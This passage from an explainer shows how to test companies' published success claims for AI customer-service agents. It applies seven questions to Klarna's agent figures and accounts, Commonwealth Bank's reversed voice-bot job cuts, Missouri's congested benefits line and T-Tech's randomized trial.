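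Spain's law comes closest to regulating outcomes, because it forbids generic replies and requires companies to explain any refusal. But the *resolución* it requires is the company's decision on a complaint, so a clear, reasoned refusal on the fourteenth working day would comply even if the customer's parcel never arrived.

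## Checking a published claim of success

Few customers or investors see a company's contact records, so most have to judge its automated service from press releases, earnings calls and news reports. Seven questions help with that.

1. What did the company count? "Handled", "contained" and even "resolved" can describe a chat that settled nothing, so look for the definition.
2. Out of what total? A share of chats leaves out phone calls and emails.
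3. Over what period? Check how long the company measured, and how long it gave customers to come back.
4. Compared with what? Similar customers in the same weeks, chosen at random, make the best comparison. Last year's figures are weaker, and a forecast is weaker still.
5. For which cases? Software that gets the easy problems will look better than staff who get the rest.
6. Who did the measuring, and what did they stand to gain from a good result?
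7. What did they leave out? Customers who gave up are the usual omission.

If a company doesn't answer a question, readers can sometimes calculate part of the answer from its other figures or find it in its accounts.

### Klarna's first month

Klarna is a Swedish payments company best known for letting shoppers buy now and pay later. Early in 2024 it gave much of its customer chat to software built on OpenAI's models. Klarna calls the software an AI assistant, but it talks to customers itself, so it is an AI agent in the sense used here. On 27 February 2024, after a month of live service, the company announced its results. OpenAI's *Klarna*, a page promoting the project, lists them:

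- The agent had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats.
- It was doing the work of 700 full-time support workers.
- Customers resolved their errands in less than two minutes, compared with 11 minutes before.
- It resolved errands more accurately, which cut repeat inquiries by 25%.
- Customers were as satisfied with it as with staff.
- Klarna estimated that it would improve 2024 profit by $40 million.

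The two-thirds figure is the share of chats in which the agent took part. Klarna didn't say how many of those chats the agent finished alone, or how many of those customers then phoned.

The two-minute figure is probably the length of a chat, since refunds take longer than that. It may also cover only the agent's chats. If the other third of chats still took 11 minutes, the average over all chats would be about five minutes.

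The figure of 700 workers doesn't fit easily with the 11 minutes. At 160 hours a month, 700 people work 6.7 million minutes, or 2.9 minutes for each of the 2.3 million conversations. Klarna's workers may have handled about four chats at once, or the 11 minutes may have included time that customers spent waiting. Klarna may also have assumed that many of the conversations would never have reached staff. The fall from 11 minutes to two is therefore not enough to conclude that Klarna needed 82% less labour per chat.

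The claim about repeat inquiries matters most, because it comes closest to measuring whether problems were solved. Klarna didn't say how long it waited for customers to return, or whether it compared the automated agent with staff in the same month or with all chats before the launch. If it compared the agent with staff, some of the difference could be due to the agent handling easier cases.

Klarna also announced its results very early. Suppose it counted returns within 14 days, customers came back evenly over those 14 days, and it included every chat from a 28-day month. Customers from the last two weeks would have had less than 14 days to return, so the measured repeat rate would be 27% too low, which is about the size of the improvement Klarna reported. The company may well have avoided this mistake, but it published nothing that would let an outsider check.

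Later statements added little. In May 2025 a spokesperson told Customer Experience Dive (2025), a trade publication, that the agent handled two-thirds of inquiries, had improved response times by 82% and had cut repeat issues by 25%. A fall from 11 minutes to two is 82%, so these figures look like the first month's results, with the time to resolve an errand now described as a response time.

### Klarna's change of course

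The same month, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski gave an interview that many readers took as an admission of failure. Bloomberg's *Klarna Slows AI-Driven Job Cuts With Call for Real People* (2025) reports that he thought his cost-cutting in customer service had gone too far and planned to recruit people so that customers could always speak to a person. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that "what you end up having is lower quality".

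Siemiatkowski's remark is worth taking seriously because he could see Klarna's internal data and, as he was preparing to list the company on the stock exchange, had little reason to criticize its service. But he gave no measure of quality, and he may have been talking about the human side of the service, since he went on to promise investment in it. Klarna said in its report for the first quarter of 2025 that consumer satisfaction had not dropped after the agent's launch. Both statements can be true if the agent's customers were satisfied while people with harder problems struggled to get help.

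Klarna also changed course less than the headlines implied. Its spokesperson told Fortune that the company was "very much still AI-first" and still wasn't replacing employees who left, apart from hiring freelance customer service workers. In November 2025, after the reported retreat, Siemiatkowski said the agent did the work of 853 full-time workers, up from 700 at the start of the year, and had saved $60 million.

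Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive that Klarna had "overpivoted to cost containment". Leggett described complaints about generic answers and an agent that couldn't handle nuanced questions, and said Klarna had laid off workers with valuable experience. The article doesn't give the number of complaints, so it's hard to judge how common these failures were.

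Klarna's accounts are a better check on the savings. Fintech Takes (2025), a newsletter, took the annual costs below from Klarna's share-listing filing. The quarterly costs come from another Customer Experience Dive article and from Klarna's published results (Klarna, 2025, 2026).

| Period | Customer service and operations | A year earlier | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $240 million | $287 million | −16% |
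| 2024 | $203 million | $240 million | −15% |
| First quarter of 2025 | $51 million | $57 million | −11% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $53 million | $44 million | +20% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $58 million | $51 million | +14% |

The $37 million fall in costs in 2024 doesn't by itself confirm the $40 million forecast. Fintech Takes points out that costs had fallen by $47 million the year before, when the agent didn't yet exist. The agent saved little if costs would have kept falling without it, but it may have saved a great deal if they would have stopped falling because Klarna was handling more purchases each year. The accounts don't show which is the case, partly because the cost line also covers operations other than customer service.

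The later rise doesn't refute the claimed $60 million saving either. Siemiatkowski may have been comparing actual costs with the cost of employing another 853 people. That would make the saving about $70,000 per person, but Klarna might never have hired that many.

Customer growth explains some of the rise. Active users grew by 32% in the year to the third quarter of 2025, so the cost per user fell by about 9%. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, active users grew by only 8%, and the cost per user rose by about 5%, to 48 cents a quarter. Klarna may be spending more on people to improve its service, or its customers may be asking harder questions as it sells them cards, memberships and longer loans. In its press release for that quarter, Klarna reports revenue up 27% but gives no figure for resolution, repeat contacts or satisfaction. Outsiders can therefore see what Klarna spends on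 service, but they can't tell whether it solves more of its customers' problems than in 2023.

### Commonwealth Bank and the disputed calls

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 90 jobs. It tied 45 of them to a new voice bot on its customer inquiries line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank said AI had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week, according to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*.

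Even if the figure is right, it can't justify cutting 45 jobs by itself. If each job was full time, at 38 hours a week, the 45 workers worked 1,710 hours a week in total, or 51 minutes for each of the 2,000 calls. At seven minutes a call, about the US average, 2,000 calls would occupy only six people, or a few more allowing for idle time between calls. The bank may have expected other savings, such as shorter calls for the remaining staff, but those would have had to be large.

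The Finance Sector Union, which represents the staff, disputed the figure itself. In *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, the union says that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. It also says the bank repeatedly refused to be open about call volumes, so the union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

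In August the bank reversed the job cuts and told Information Age, an Australian technology publication, that it had been wrong to decide it no longer needed the 45 jobs. It also admitted that workloads had increased, according to *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025), a summary of a newspaper report. The bank apologised to the workers and let them choose between staying and taking voluntary redundancy.

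The rise in workloads is well established, because the bank admitted it and, unlike the union, which wanted to save the jobs, had no interest in doing so. The bank and the union could still both have been right about the calls. Suppose staff answered 40,000 calls a week before the bot was introduced. Customers then make 43,000 a week and the bot settles 2,000 of them, which leaves 41,000 for staff. The bank can say that the bot removed 2,000 calls, and the union can say that staff now get 1,000 more, but a manager deciding how many people to employ needs the union's figure.

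The reversal shows that the bank misjudged its staffing, but not that the bot gave bad answers or that customers were worse off. Calls may have risen for reasons unrelated to the bot, because the bot failed and people rang back, or because callers hung up in long queues and redialled. The bank could separate these causes by counting callers instead of calls and checking which of them had spoken to the bot first. Neither side published such a count. There is also no public evidence for a bank spokesman's claim, quoted in Cyber Daily's *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash* (2025), that the technology was "making it easier and faster for customers to get help".

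### Missouri's benefits line

Government agencies often report how fast they answer the phone, but these figures can leave out a lot. Missouri's food benefits line is a good example because a court examined what happened to its callers.

Applicants must complete an interview within 30 days. The state has federal permission not to schedule interviews, so it sends each applicant a letter asking them to phone within five days of applying. In *Holmes v. Knodell*, a federal judge found that the state's phone system was so congested that denying people benefits for missing the interview violated their right to a fair procedure. The judge blamed an "inadequate automated system and understaffed offices". Daw and colleagues believe this is the first time a court has found that a call centre's operation violated this constitutional right.

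The average speed to answer excludes callers who hang up, and the 32% abandonment rate covers only calls that got into the interview queue. Some plaintiffs called ten to twenty times without getting through. If each call had an independent 32% chance of failing, about one caller in 90,000 would fail ten times in a row. Either many calls failed before they reached the queue, or the same people kept calling at the worst times. The 32% rate is therefore a poor measure of how likely an applicant was to get an interview.

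Counting applicants gives a clearer picture, but here too it matters which total the share is taken from. Daw and colleagues write in several places that about half of all *denials* were procedural, meaning that the state refused the application for something like a missed interview, not because the person was ineligible. Elsewhere they write that in one month of 2023 the state denied half of all *applicants* for missing the interview. If 1,000 people apply and the state denies 400, the first version means 200 procedural denials, while the second means 500, which is more than all the denials. The first version is probably right, since the judge's comment, as they report it, was also about denials.

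The usual audits would not have caught this, because federal reviewers check random samples of case files mainly for wrong payments. A state can do well in those reviews while eligible families can't get through. It would be better to ask, as the National Audit Office asked HMRC, whether callers sent online had solved their problem there.

Outsiders can test whether people get through by calling a service themselves. Staff of the US senator Elizabeth Warren called the Social Security Administration every hour, faced waits of 100 minutes and reached a person on only half of the calls. This method counts failed calls, which an agency's own average can leave out. But test callers have no real problem to settle, so their calls reveal little about whether people's problems get solved. The test calls the Internal Revenue Service once used to assess its own phone lines had the same weakness.

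On-demand phone interviews can work. Daw and colleagues cite a field experiment in Los Angeles in which letting applicants call when it suited them raised approvals by 6% and long-term participation by 2%. The experiment measured whether applicants got the benefit they were calling about. Missouri made a similar offer in its letter but had only 200 to 300 workers for all of its calls. The state estimated that it needed more than 400 for interviews alone to answer 80% of calls within two minutes.

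### A claim that holds up

Readers can answer nearly all of the questions from Stoianov and colleagues' paper on T-Tech's test of its referral-programme agent. The test concerns the same outcome as Klarna's most important claim.

| Question | Klarna: repeat inquiries fell by 25% | T-Tech: fewer repeat contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Counted what? | "Repeat inquiries", with no definition | Conversations followed by another contact |
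| Out of what? | Not stated | All conversations in each group, more than 17,000 |
| Over what period? | One month of service, follow-up not stated | 24 hours, 48 hours and five days |
| Compared with what? | Not stated | Customers randomly assigned to the older scripted bot |
| For which cases? | Not stated | Questions about one referral programme |
| Who measured it? | Klarna | T-Tech |
| Left out | Customers who gave up | Customers who gave up, and any comparison with staff |

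T-Tech had as much interest in a good result as Klarna did, but it published enough detail for readers to see that its agent's lead shrank after the second day. If it had published only the 48-hour figure, the agent would have looked about twice as good as it does in the five-day figure, and nobody outside the company could have known.

The remaining claim is modest because it covers a single programme and compares the agent only with a scripted bot. Someone deciding whether to replace support workers with such an agent would need a test that compares it with staff and includes a survey of customers who never came back.
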